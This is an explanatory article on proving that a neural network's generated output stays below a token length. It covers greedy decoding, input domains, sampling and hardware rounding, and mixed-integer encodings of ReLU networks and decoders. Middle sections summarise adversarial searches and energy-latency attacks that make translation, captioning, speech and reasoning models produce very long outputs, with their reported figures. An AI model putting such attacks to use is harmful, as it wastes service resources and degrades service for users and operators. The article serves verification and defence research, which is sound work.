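# Proving that a neural network's output stays below a given length

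## What a bound on output length claims

Neural networks that translate sentences, caption images or answer questions produce text of no fixed length. They generate it piece by piece, and the same computation that produces the text also produces the signal to stop. A bound on output length is a mathematical claim that, for every input in a stated set, the network produces this signal before the output exceeds a given number of pieces. Proving such a claim is part of neural network verification, in which researchers try to prove how a trained network behaves on whole sets of inputs, most of which nobody will ever run.

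*Knowing When to Stop* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) posed the problem in this form, for largely practical reasons. A company that offers a model over the cloud pays for each piece of text it generates, so an attacker who finds inputs with very long outputs can make the service waste computation, in the worst case until other customers get no service. Programs that take the model's output as input may also fail if they expect a certain length. The researchers also saw a scientific use for the problem, because overlong outputs expose states in which a network gets stuck, for example when a translation ends in a row of question marks.

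Wang and colleagues were, to the best of their knowledge, the first to formally verify recurrent models with variable output length. A recurrent network carries a vector of numbers, its state, from one step to the next. Their claim to be first is fairly narrow, because other groups had already used the same kind of solver to verify feed-forward networks, which compute an output of fixed size in one pass. Wang and colleagues added a way to handle the loop in which each piece of output becomes input to the next step. They completed proofs only for a small model that reads rows of handwritten digits.

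### How a model comes to stop

The pieces are called tokens, and they come from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, a fragment of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. At each step the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, which leaves their order unchanged. The end-of-sequence token, EOS, stands for no text, and the output ends when the decoding procedure picks it.

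Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit at every step. For an input x it takes the first token, y₀, from logits that depend on x alone. The network then computes fresh logits from x and y₀ together, the procedure takes y₁ from those, and so on:

y₀ = argmax P(· | x)

yₜ₊₁ = argmax P(· | x, y₀, …, yₜ), as long as yₜ is not EOS

Here argmax means the token with the highest probability. Nothing in the procedure is random, so in exact arithmetic the same input always gives the same output. The output can still be sensitive to small changes in the input, because a change that flips one early token also changes the input to every later step.

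The output length, ℓ(x), is the index t of the first yₜ that equals EOS. Numbering starts at zero, so ℓ(x) is also the number of tokens before EOS. For example, one translation that Wang and colleagues print is "The weapon is issued and handed over by the fence." Its ten words and full stop make eleven tokens, and EOS comes at the twelfth step, so ℓ(x) is 11. If EOS never comes, ℓ(x) has no finite value, and it is natural to call it infinite.

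### The specification

A length specification has two parameters, a set of inputs S (the input domain) and a whole number K:

for all x in S: ℓ(x) ≤ K

Under the specification, greedy decoding must reach EOS within the first K + 1 steps on every input in S. Any x in S with ℓ(x) > K is a counterexample, and a single counterexample makes the specification false.

The same condition has a form that refers only to logits. Take the largest logit of any token other than EOS and subtract the logit of EOS. While this difference, the continuation margin, is positive, the output goes on; at the first step where it is negative, the output stops. A counterexample is therefore an input in S whose continuation margin stays positive through all of the first K + 1 steps. (At exactly zero there is a tie, and a careful statement of the claim has to include the rule for breaking it.)

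Whoever makes the claim chooses the bound K. For each picture of digits, Wang and colleagues set K to the number of digits the picture contained, so a proof meant that no permitted change to the picture could add a digit to the caption. A larger K gives a weaker claim, but that may be enough for a program that uses the output.

### Which inputs the claim covers

A proof covers only the inputs in S, so much of what the bound claims depends on how S is defined. Wang and colleagues define one kind of domain for images and another for text, each built around a single reference input.

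For images, pixel values lie between −1 and 1, and the domain S(x, δ) contains every image in that range whose pixels each differ from the corresponding pixel of x by at most δ. With δ = 0.1, each pixel may move up or down by a twentieth of the full range, independently of the others. The digit pictures measure 28 by 112 pixels, so the domain is a box in 3,136 dimensions, described completely by two inequalities per pixel. The box contains infinitely many points, so testing cannot check them all.

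For text, δ is the share of tokens that an attacker may replace. The domain contains every sequence of the same length n that differs from the original in at most δn positions, rounded up. Rounding can noticeably raise the share in short sentences. With δ = 0.3 and six tokens, the attacker can replace two, a third of the sentence. These domains are finite but very large. The translation model in the same work has an input vocabulary of 36,548 tokens, so a ten-token sentence with three replacements has about 6 × 10¹⁵ variants.

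A bound on all strings up to some length, with no reference input, is even harder to verify because the number of strings grows exponentially with the length. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a sound verifier that can only query the model as a black box must, in the worst case, make a number of queries proportional to the size of the domain. Practical verification needs domains structured enough to describe compactly, such as the pixel box.

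Neither kind of domain matches what people would call "similar inputs". Most variants of a sentence with three random replacements are gibberish that an honest user would not type but an attacker might. Yet the text domain leaves out the same sentence with one word added, and the image domain leaves out most slightly shifted copies of the picture. A proof for one reference image also does not carry over to the next. Each proof concerns one model together with one S and one K, so "verified model" is a loose description.

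### Which decoding rule, and in which arithmetic

The definition of ℓ(x) assumes greedy decoding, but many systems instead sample each token at random according to its probability. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so under plain sampling EOS is never certain, and an output longer than K tokens is always possible, however unlikely. The specification as written is therefore false for every model sampled this way. It has to be replaced with the claim that, for all x in S, the probability that the output exceeds K tokens is at most some small number ε.

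Some sampling rules fall between greedy decoding and sampling from all tokens. The sampling experiments in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) use a common setting that draws only from the top tokens that together hold 95 percent of the probability. Under such a rule, EOS can be the only token left to draw, so a length bound can again hold with certainty. However, the verifier would have to rule out a longer output on every path the sampler might take, whereas greedy decoding leaves only one path per input.

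Greedy decoding is less deterministic on real hardware than in theory. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which a chip adds up a long list of numbers affects the last digits of a logit. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how this can make the same prompt produce different tokens depending on whether a server processes it alone or in a batch with other requests. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, the rounding determines which one the decoder selects.

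The effect on length can be large. Yuan and colleagues ran four language models with greedy decoding under twelve hardware configurations, varying the type and number of graphics processors and the batch size. For one reasoning model (a model that writes out long intermediate working before it answers) on a set of competition mathematics problems, the standard deviation of a problem's output length across configurations averaged about 9,190 tokens in BF16, a 16-bit number format. In 32-bit arithmetic, the figure fell to zero on that set but was still about 139 tokens on another set of mathematics problems. For a non-reasoning model of similar size, the BF16 figure on the competition problems was about 211 tokens.

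A proof about exact arithmetic applies to a running system only if the highest-scoring token outscores the next one by more than the rounding error at the steps that affect the bound, or if the specification already allows for that error.

### Which tokens count

K counts tokens, so the amount of text it allows depends on the model's vocabulary. In the digit model, each token is one digit. In the translation model, a token can be a fragment of a word, so "Related dis-satisfied", its translation of one German word, is two words but three tokens. EOS takes a decoding step but does not count towards the length.

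Much of what reasoning models generate never reaches the user. According to OpenAI's developer documentation page *Reasoning models*, these hidden tokens take up room in the model's context and are billed as output, and their number can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands. In the page's sample usage record, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens are reasoning tokens. A bound of 200 tokens on the visible answer would hold there, but it would be of little use for limiting computation. To limit computation, ℓ(x) has to count every token the decoder emits.

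### Proved, refuted, unknown

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and returns one of three verdicts. "Proved" means it has established that ℓ(x) ≤ K for every x in S. "Refuted" means it has found a counterexample. "Unknown" means it has done neither, so the specification may be true or false.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false specification proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always ends with a proof or a counterexample. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires, as part of soundness, that every reported counterexample be genuine, while *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) puts that requirement under completeness. The choice matters little for output length, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the model on it for K + 1 steps.

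A false proof is much harder to catch. *SoundnessBench* (2024), a set of tests for verifiers, points out that a method can be sound on paper but unsound in practice because of bugs in its code. A counterexample would expose the error, but when nobody can find one, it is hard to tell whether the proof is correct. The scoring rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) penalize errors heavily. A correct counterexample earns 10 points, an incorrect result loses 150 points, and an "unknown" or a timeout scores zero.

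A program that always returned "unknown" would be sound, but it would prove nothing. Incomplete verifiers can prove some specifications by calculating with a simplified set that contains every output the network can produce on S, and usually others. If this set contains no overlong output, the specification is proved. If it does contain one, the network may never actually produce it, so the verifier returns "unknown". Complete verifiers avoid this in principle, but *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) points out that under a time limit they behave like incomplete ones and resolve only a fraction of the queries. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the share of images with a completed proof as a lower bound on the share for which the specification holds.

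### Why a cutoff does not settle the matter

One objection to proving a length bound is that a service can enforce one without a theorem, by stopping the generation loop after K tokens, whatever the model is doing.

The objection is mostly right about computation. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that slow models down, notes that each emitted token takes one decoding step, so a limit on output tokens also limits the work of decoding (though not the work of reading the prompt). According to the survey, such hard limits are the only way of controlling the length of a model's reasoning that guarantees an upper bound. Training or prompting a model to be brief lowers the usual length but guarantees nothing under attack.

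But with a limit of K tokens, the length becomes the smaller of ℓ(x) and K, which is at most K for any model, including one that would never have stopped. The bound holds because of the program around the model, and the answer may be unfinished. *Stop reasons and fallback*, in Anthropic's Claude documentation, lists separate codes for a reply that ended naturally and one that hit the limit. It warns that a cut-off reply may contain an incomplete call to an external tool, which the developer must request again with a higher limit. OpenAI warns that a reasoning model can reach the limit before it produces any visible text, so that the customer pays and receives no answer.

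Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured how much cutting off a model's answers lowers its score. He ran Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding on 1,319 school mathematics problems and changed only the limit on new tokens. With a limit of 256, 59.2 percent of the answers were cut off and the model scored 51.55 percent. With a limit of 1,024, two or three answers (0.2 percent) were still cut off, and the score rose to 93.18 percent. The experiment could not show how the model would behave on problems outside the set.

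The length specification requires the model to reach EOS without help. This is still a weak requirement, since a model that always output EOS at the first step would satisfy it for every K. Anthropic describes a mild real case in which replies of two or three tokens have no content but still count as naturally complete. The specification rules out overlong answers but places no requirement on answer quality.

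A proof and a cutoff complement each other. If the specification holds for S and K, a limit of K + 1 decoding steps never interrupts an answer to an input in S, and it still protects the service against inputs outside S. Downstream programs need this assurance because they require outputs that are both bounded and complete. A proof helps less against denial of service, because the limit already caps the damage. However, operators have to set the limit high enough for the longest legitimate answer. Yuan and colleagues allowed their reasoning models 32,768 tokens. Under a limit like that, an attacker could make the model generate many times the few hundred tokens that a prompt would normally need. A proved bound close to the normal length would rule this out for the inputs it covers.

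## Searching for an input that breaks the bound

A single counterexample refutes a length specification, and a search can sometimes find one quickly. A false specification has no proof, so it makes sense to search for a counterexample before attempting a proof. Wang and colleagues attacked three models before they tried to verify one.

The target of the search is the longest output that any input in the domain produces:

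max ℓ(x) over all x in S

The specification is true exactly when this maximum is no greater than K. A search can only raise the lower bound on the maximum. If it finds an output of 312 tokens, the maximum is at least 312 but may be much higher. A proof gives an upper bound. For this reason, Gu and colleagues reserve the term "worst case" for a maximum that has been proved or established exhaustively. Most of the studies in their survey report only the most resource-intensive inputs that a search found.

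### A substitute for length

Many searches for inputs that make a network fail follow a gradient. For each number in the input, the gradient gives the rate at which a chosen quantity changes as that number changes. The search changes every number slightly in the direction that moves the quantity toward failure, recomputes the gradient and repeats.

A gradient-based search cannot use length as the chosen quantity. Length is a whole number, so a slight change to the pixels almost always leaves it the same, and the gradient is zero. At the rare points where the length does change, it jumps, so the gradient is undefined.

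Wang and colleagues instead minimized a substitute that they computed from the logits. Suppose that decoding an input x currently takes k steps, including the step that produces EOS, and write oₜ[z] for the logit of token z at step t, counting from 1. The substitute is

J(x) = Σ (t = 1 to k) of max{ oₜ[EOS] − max over z ≠ EOS of oₜ[z], −ε }

where ε is a positive constant. The difference inside the braces is the continuation margin with its sign reversed, so it is positive where decoding would stop. Unlike the length, it changes gradually with the input, so its gradient shows which small changes bring the model closer to continuing even while the output stays the same.

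The outer maximum stops any single step from contributing less than −ε. Suppose there are three steps with continuation margins of 3, 2 and −0.5, so that decoding stops at the third. Without the limit, the sum would be −3 − 2 + 0.5 = −4.5. Changing the input so that the margins became 5, 2 and −1 would lower the sum to −6, even though EOS would win the third step by a wider margin. With ε = 1, the same change raises the sum from −1.5 to −1, so the search rejects it. The first two steps already contribute the minimum of −1 each, so the search can lower the sum only by raising the margin at the third step, where the output ends.

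If J(x) reaches its minimum of −kε, some other token scores at least ε higher than EOS at each of the k steps, so the output has at least k tokens. With k = K + 1, such an input is a counterexample. A negative J(x) is not enough, since both sums in the example are negative and both outputs still stop at the third step. Running the model and counting the output tokens is the reliable way to check an input.

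The substitute can also jump, because a small change of input that flips an early token abruptly changes the logits at all later steps. The gradient describes the substitute only while the chosen tokens stay the same. Like other gradient searches, this one can settle at a point where no small change helps, even though a better input exists elsewhere in the domain.

### Searching over images and over text

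For images, Wang and colleagues used projected gradient descent. Each iteration moves every pixel a small distance in the direction that lowers J(x), then projects the result back into the domain. For the pixel box, this means setting each pixel to the nearest value that is within δ of its original value and between −1 and 1.

Text needs another method because there is nothing halfway between two words. But the model turns each input token into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and vectors can be mixed. The researchers gave every token in the input vocabulary an adjustable score at each position under attack. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the model receives a randomly perturbed mixture of embeddings instead of a single token's embedding. A setting called the temperature controls how close each mixture comes to a single token. Gradient descent can then adjust the scores,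 and at the end the search draws one token for each position according to the final weights.

This procedure optimizes mixtures, but only real sentences count as counterexamples. A mixture that works well may lose its effect when the search replaces it with whole tokens. When δ is below 1, the search also covers only part of the domain, because it first picks the positions to change at random, then looks for substitutes only there.

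### The results of 2019

Wang and colleagues first tested the small model that reads rows of one to three handwritten digits, using 100 images and six values of the radius δ. For each image and radius, they tried 10,000 random variants and, separately, 10,000 steps of gradient descent. At radii of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, neither method produced a longer output for any image. At larger radii, gradient descent produced longer outputs. With δ = 0.1, it altered an image that the model had correctly read as 6, 1 so that the model read 6, 1, 1. With δ = 0.25, it found an image of a single 3 that the model read as 3, 3, 5, 3, although no output on the training images had been longer than three digits.

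The second target, Show-and-Tell, is a much larger model that writes captions for photographs. Its training captions had at most 20 words. The researchers attacked 500 photographs at a radius of 0.5, which lets every pixel move by a quarter of the full range in either direction. Only one attack produced a caption longer than 20 words, and it had 25. The researchers attributed the scarcity of long captions to the model's strong bias towards captions of the usual length and to saturated gates in its decoder. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much information passes from one step to the next, and a saturated gate is so close to 0 or 1 that changes in the input barely affect it. Saturation also shrinks the gradient, which would make this kind of search harder even if long captions were possible.

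The third target, a German-to-English translation model, was much easier to break. Its developers had limited outputs to 50 tokens in training, and its translations of the 100 test sentences all stayed within 75. For each of three values of δ, random search tried 10,000 variants of every sentence, or a million variants per value. With 30 percent of the input tokens open to change, it found 79 outputs longer than 100 tokens. It found 11 with 50 percent open to change and 3 with 100 percent. The longest output had 312 tokens and came from a variant of a six-token sentence.

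These counts fall as the domain grows, even though a larger domain has at least as many counterexamples. Every sentence that an attacker can reach by changing 30 percent of the tokens is also in the domain where every token may change. The counterexamples in the larger domain are spread among far more sentences, so a low failure rate in random testing is poor evidence that a large domain is safe. Even a rate of 3 in a million refutes the specification for the sentences concerned.

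With all tokens open to change, 10 percent of gradient search attacks produced more than 100 tokens. In the most extreme case, an input of three tokens gave an output of 575. Gradient search did less well when it could change fewer tokens. Wang and colleagues state that with all tokens open it succeeded 1000 times as often as random search, but their own counts give a ratio of about 33,000 (10 percent against 3 in a million). They may have used the random rate with 30 percent of tokens open, which was 79 in a million and would give a ratio of about 1,270. Neither ratio accounts for the amount of computation. One random trial runs the model once, while each gradient attack used 800 iterations. Per iteration, the advantage with all tokens open is only about 40 times, and it is smaller in computing time because each iteration also computes a gradient.

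The researchers then let the search replace the embeddings at the chosen positions with any vectors, including ones that match no token. Every such attack produced more than 500 tokens. Nobody can type these inputs, so they are not counterexamples, but they show that the decoder itself is easy to keep running. The main obstacle for the search was the restriction to real tokens.

Most of the long translations ended with one or a few words repeated over and over. In a recurrent decoder, a repeated token can bring the state back to nearly the same point at each step. The logits then hardly change either, so a token that scored higher than EOS at one step continues to do so at later steps.

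### Longer outputs from newer models

Later work extended the attack to most kinds of model whose output length is not fixed in advance. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) lists attacks that maximize the number of decoding steps, including attacks from 2022 against translation and captioning models, from 2023 against speech recognition models, and from 2024 against models that answer questions about images. It also describes an earlier case study in which Shumailov and colleagues slowed Microsoft Azure's translation service by a factor of 6,000.

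Some of these attacks needed only very small changes. Gu and colleagues report that NMTSloth, an attack that altered a single character or token, raised the processing time of three public translation systems by 85 to 3,153 percent. Captioning was less safe than the 2019 experiment suggested. NICGSlowDown raised captioning time by up to 484 percent with image changes that people did not notice. For models that take images and produce text, another attack increased the mean output length about eightfold.

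Such factors depend heavily on the token limit. When an attacked model runs until the limit, the reported factor is the limit divided by the normal length. With a normal answer of 100 tokens, the same attack would count as 10× under a limit of 1,000 and as 50× under a limit of 5,000. The NMTSloth paper reports that 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models had limits between 500 and 600 tokens, far above the length of a typical translation. For a length specification, an output that hits the limit is a counterexample for every K below the limit. It doesn't show whether the model would have stopped soon afterwards or never.

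In *Never Stop Speaking*, Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) attacked models that take in speech and answer in speech, using changes to the recordings that were too small to hear. Output was limited to 1,024 tokens. The mean output of a model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 198 to 942 tokens, and its output reached the limit for 87 percent of the attacked recordings. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the mean rose from 214 to 920. Much of the added output was silence. Random noise left the means almost unchanged, at 206 and 211 tokens, so a developer who tested only with noise would have missed the problem.

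Gu and colleagues cite inputs that make text-only language models produce outputs roughly 2 to 13 times the normal length when the attacker has full access to the model. The same inputs lengthened the outputs of related models by only 1.5 to 2.5 times.

Reasoning models leave more room for attack because long outputs are normal for them. In *Chatter Attack*, Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) added 20 tokens before questions from three mathematics problem sets and measured the mean output length of three reasoning models. The table gives the normal mean, the mean under their strongest attack with full access to the model, and the ratio between them.

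| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-7B | 424 → 13,346 (31.5×) | 1,271 → 9,578 (7.5×) | 411 → 7,429 (18.1×) |
| QwQ-32B | 991 → 3,298 (3.3×) | 3,007 → 5,303 (1.8×) | 3,956 → 6,915 (1.7×) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 253 → 1,980 (7.8×) | 390 → 1,893 (4.9×) | 113 → 911 (8.1×) |

The headline figure of 31.5× comes from the smallest model on its easiest problems. QwQ-32B, which already writes long answers, less than doubled its output on two of the three sets. Accuracy usually fell. On MATH-500 the smallest model went from 92.5 percent correct to 16.4 percent, which Miao and colleagues attribute mainly to outputs that hit the token limit before reaching an answer. They treat generation as random sampling, so the mean lengths are evidence about typical outputs under attack. A strict counterexample would require rerunning an attacked prompt with greedy decoding.

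All these studies searched for long outputs and published the searches that worked, so they don't show how often an ordinary user would get one. But they make it implausible that a modern model satisfies a tight length bound over a large domain just because its outputs are short in normal use.

### Effects on other users

A long output may slow a service only slightly for other users. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, ran Qwen3-8B on one graphics processor with vLLM, a widely used serving program, and replaced part of the traffic with requests that caused very long outputs. Even when these made up 50 to 75 percent of requests, other users waited about 3 to 5.7 percent longer for their first token and received later tokens about 7 percent more slowly.

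The explanation is a scheduling method called continuous batching. A server processes several requests together to use its hardware efficiently. In older systems, the whole group had to wait for its longest request to finish. With continuous batching, the server admits a new request as soon as any one finishes, so an endless output occupies one place in the group while new requests continue to pass through the others. Wang, Fan and colleagues derive a limit on the average delay that does not depend on the length of the attacker's output, assuming that the server has spare memory and is not close to full load. They also show that delays become severe once the server runs out of memory.

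Miao and colleagues got a less reassuring result from an emulated service that received 20 requests a minute. When 10 percent of these were attacks, the time to the first token rose two- to threefold, and output speed fell from about 80 tokens a second to below 60. The two results conflict less than they seem to. In a related test with a weaker form of the attack, the wait nearly doubled, but only from 22 to 40 milliseconds, too little for a person to notice. That server was also almost idle beforehand, with about two requests running at a time, so any extra load would look large as a percentage. Limiting output tokens cut the number of requests running during the attack from 17.4 to 6.2, still about three times the normal level.

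Continuous batching therefore makes length bounds less useful for protecting other customers, at least on servers with spare capacity. It doesn't reduce the cost of a long output to whoever pays for the request, or help a program that expects a short answer.

### When testing every input is a proof

If S is finite and small enough, one can run the model on every input in S. Finding an output longer than K refutes the specification, and finding none proves it. This proof needs no access to the model's weights and no assumptions about its architecture. Each run can stop after K + 1 steps. Letting every run continue to EOS instead gives the exact maximum length, which is the smallest K for which the specification holds.

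The feasibility of this depends on the number of inputs. If a text has n positions, each position has m permitted substitutes, and an attacker may change at most r positions, the domain contains

Σ (j = 0 to r) of C(n, j) · mʲ

inputs, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j positions out of n. The table works this out for 20 positions with 50 substitutes each, on a system that completes 1,000 outputs a second.

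| Changes allowed | Inputs in the domain | Time to run them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 | 1 second |
| 2 | 476,001 | 8 minutes |
| 3 | 142,976,001 | 40 hours |
| 4 | about 3 × 10¹⁰ | almost a year |
| 20 | about 1.4 × 10³⁴ | about 4 × 10²³ years |

One change is trivial to check and two are easy. With every position free, no conceivable computer could finish.

Even with a full vocabulary, it is feasible to check every input that differs from a sentence by a single token. The 2019 translation model accepts 36,548 different input tokens, so a ten-token sentence with at most one replacement has 365,471 variants. Wang and colleagues ran a million random trials for each setting, which would have been enough to test every variant of two such sentences and so prove or disprove the bound for them. Sampling randomly from larger domains gave them a broader picture of how the model fails, but it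 could not prove that the bound holds.

Exhaustive testing also accounts for the hardware's rounding, which proofs about exact arithmetic ignore, so the result applies directly to the system an operator uses. But the result holds only for the configuration tested, so the operator would have to repeat the runs after a change of processor or batch size.

The pixel box around an image contains infinitely many points in theory, but digital pictures usually store each pixel at one of 256 levels, which lie about 0.0078 apart on a scale from −1 to 1. For pictures stored this way, the boxes of radius 0.001 and 0.005 around a digit picture contain only the original, so running the model once settles the specification. At radius 0.01, each of the 3,136 pixels can move by one level, which gives at least 10⁹⁴⁴ pictures that a proof has to cover in a single calculation.

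## Encoding the decoder as a mixed-integer program

A list of equations and inequalities can describe what a model does on all 10⁹⁴⁴ pictures at once, which is too many for a computer to run one at a time. Wang and colleagues wrote such a list to search for a counterexample. The unknowns are the pixels of an input in the domain, every number the network computes from those pixels, and the tokens that greedy decoding picks. A general-purpose solver looks for values that satisfy the whole list and make the output too long. If none exist, the length specification holds.

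Nearly every line of the list is linear, meaning that it multiplies variables by constants and adds the results. The computation also includes either-or choices, such as between two tokens, which linear constraints alone cannot express. For each choice, the encoding adds variables that can only be 0 or 1, which makes the problem a mixed-integer program (MIP).

### What a MIP solver does

Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025), in *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*, describe a recent version of SCIP, the solver that Wang and colleagues used. In its linear form, a MIP asks for the values v that

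minimize cᵀv subject to Av ≥ d

where c, A and d contain fixed numbers, each entry of v may have a lower and an upper limit, and some entries must be whole numbers. To maximize a quantity, one minimizes its negative.

The problem would be a linear program without the whole-number requirement, and solvers can handle even large linear programs efficiently. The requirement makes it NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. The standard approach is branch and bound, which Land and Doig invented in 1960. *Operational Research* (2023) describes it as a sequence of relaxed linear programs arranged in a tree.

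A small packing problem shows how the solver works. A hiker can carry 10 kilograms and has two items to choose from, a tent that weighs 6 kilograms and is worth 5 points, and a stove that weighs 5 kilograms and is worth 4. The solver first relaxes the problem by allowing fractions of items. The best relaxed answer is the whole tent and 0.8 of the stove, worth 8.2 points. No packing of whole items can be worth more than this, because the relaxed problem allows those packings too.

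The solver then branches on the fractional item, the stove. Without the stove, the best packing is the tent alone, worth 5. This is a real packing, so the solver keeps it as the best so far. With the stove, the relaxed answer adds five sixths of the tent, for a value of about 8.17. That exceeds 5, so the solver branches again, this time on the tent. The stove without the tent is worth only 4, and the two together weigh too much, so the optimum is 5. At each point in the tree, the relaxed value is an upper limit on the value of any real answer below it, so the solver discards any branch whose limit is no better than the best real answer so far.

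In the worst case, the tree doubles in size with every 0-or-1 variable. Solvers usually avoid searching most of it, partly by adding cuts, which are extra linear constraints that exclude fractional answers without excluding any whole-number ones. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, cite measurements of MIP solvers becoming between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware combined.

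### The input domain and the linear layers

For a picture with reference pixels rᵢ and a radius δ, the pixel box enters the program as

max(−1, rᵢ − δ) ≤ xᵢ ≤ min(1, rᵢ + δ)

The pixels xᵢ are unknowns that the solver may set to any values within these limits. The description is the same length whether the box holds one stored picture or 10⁹⁴⁴ of them.

According to *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, a MIP can represent any domain that is a union of polyhedra, meaning regions with flat sides. Wang and colleagues ran their verifier only on images, but a MIP could also represent their text domain. Each position in the sentence would need a 0-or-1 variable for every permitted token, with exactly one of them equal to 1. An inequality would limit the number of positions that differ from the original.

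A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a constant:

p = Wx + b

Training has fixed W and b, so this is a linear equation in the unknowns x and p, and it goes into the program unchanged. Convolutions, average pooling and the shortcut connections in some image networks are also linear.

Softmax is not linear, but the encoding doesn't need it, because greedy decoding depends only on which logit is largest.

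### ReLU units

Between the linear layers, networks apply a nonlinear function to each number separately. The digit model uses the rectified linear unit, ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

h = max(p, 0)

The graph of this function has two straight pieces, and one 0-or-1 variable is enough to select between them. Suppose that p always lies between a lower limit l < 0 and an upper limit u > 0. With a switch s that must be 0 or 1, the constraints are

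h ≥ 0

h ≥ p

h ≤ u · s

h ≤ p − l · (1 − s)

If s = 1, the fourth constraint becomes h ≤ p, which together with the second, h ≥ p, forces h = p. The first constraint, h ≥ 0, then rules out a negative p, and the third has no effect because p never exceeds u. If s = 0, the third constraint becomes h ≤ 0, which together with the first forces h = 0. The second then rules out a positive p, and the fourth becomes h ≤ p − l, which has no effect because p is never below l. So for each value of p, the constraints allow exactly one value of h, the one the network would compute.

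Textbooks call this the big-M method, where M is a constant large enough to switch a constraint off. Here the constants are u and −l. Stronger encodings exist, but *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) reports that big-M is still the most widely used for ReLU networks. According to Vidal and Ferry, the strongest alternative for a single unit has not replaced it because it adds variables and constraints for every input of every unit, and the larger program can slow the solver more than the better relaxation speeds it up.

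Many units don't need a 0-or-1 variable. If l ≥ 0, the unit always passes its input through, so the program can contain h = p. If u ≤ 0, it can contain h = 0. Both kinds of unit are called stable, and only unstable units, with l < 0 < u, need the variable. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* counts the unstable units in several image classifiers. In one, a digit classifier trained to resist small changes, an average of about 116 of the 4,804 ReLUs were unstable when each pixel could move by up to a fifth of its range.

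Relaxing s, so that it may take any value between 0 and 1, turns these constraints into part of a linear program, as *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) describes. One can then eliminate s altogether. The third constraint allows a larger h as s rises and the fourth allows a smaller one, so h can be largest where the two limits are equal, which gives

h ≤ u · (p − l) / (u − l)

The upper bound on h in the relaxation is the line from (p = l, h = 0) to (p = u, h = u). Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ p, it encloses a triangle that contains the graph of the ReLU. Inside the triangle, h can be larger than the ReLU's actual output, so a relaxed solution can have an overlong output that the network never produces.

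### Where the limits come from

The constraints need numbers for l and u before the solver starts. Wang and colleagues computed them with interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit through the network one layer at a time. To find the lowest possible value of a weighted sum, it takes the lower limit of each input with a positive weight and the upper limit of each input with a negative weight:

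l = W⁺l′ + W⁻u′ + b

u = W⁺u′ + W⁻l′ + b

Here l′ and u′ are the limits from the previous layer, W⁺ is the weight matrix with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ is the matrix with its positive entries set to zero. For example, if x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1, then 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 lies between −2 and 3. A ReLU turns these limits into 0 and 3, which the next layer uses as its l′ and u′.

For the first layer of a network whose input pixels vary independently, these limits are the best possible. In later layers they are usually too wide, because interval arithmetic ignores how the units' values depend on each other. If two units both equal x, which lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always zero, yet interval arithmetic puts it between −1 and 1. Solving a small linear program for each unit gives tighter limits but takes more computation.

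If the limits are too wide, the program remains exact because the binary variables still select the right piece of the ReLU, but its relaxation is weaker. Limits that are too narrow are worse because they exclude behavior the network can produce, so the solver may prove a false specification.

### The greedy choice and the next input

The part that Wang and colleagues added to earlier encodings is the loop from each chosen token to the next input.

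Write oₜ[z] for the logit of token z at step t, counting from 1 as before. Each token gets its own 0-or-1 variable cₜ[z], equal to 1 if greedy decoding picks z at step t. One further variable, mₜ, holds the largest logit. The constraints are

mₜ ≥ oₜ[z] for every token z

mₜ ≤ oₜ[z] + (U − l[z]) · (1 − cₜ[z]) for every token z

Σ cₜ[z] = 1, summed over all tokens

where l[z] is the lower limit of the logit of z and U is the highest upper limit of any logit at that step.

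The sum constraint makes cₜ[z] = 1 for exactly one token z. For that token, the second constraint becomes mₜ ≤ oₜ[z], while the first requires mₜ to be at least as large as every logit, so only a token with the highest logit can satisfy both. For every other token, the right-hand side of the second constraint is at least U, so the constraint never restricts mₜ.

If two tokens tie for the highest logit, the constraints allow either choice, so a proof covers every rule for breaking ties between ordinary tokens. A reported counterexample might depend on a choice the real decoder would not make, so it is worth checking by running the model.

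The encoding can also leave out tokens that cannot outscore all the others. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* shows that a candidate can be dropped from a maximum without changing the result if its upper limit is no higher than another candidate's lower limit. In the digit classifier above, this eliminated an average of nearly six of the ten labels. In a decoder, a dropped token needs no 0-or-1 variable and no longer widens the limits on the next input.

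Before the next step, the model turns the chosen token into its embedding, which the encoding writes as a sum over the whole vocabulary:

next input = Σ cₜ[z] · emb[z]

Exactly one coefficient is 1 and the rest are 0, so the sum equals the embedding of the chosen token. The expression stays linear because the embeddings are constants from the trained model. Wang and colleagues bounded each coordinate of the next input by the smallest and largest values of that coordinate over all token embeddings.

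The program then unrolls the network by including a copy of the decoder for each step. All copies share the same weights, but each has its own variables for the state, the logits and the chosen token. Each copy receives its input and state from the previous one.

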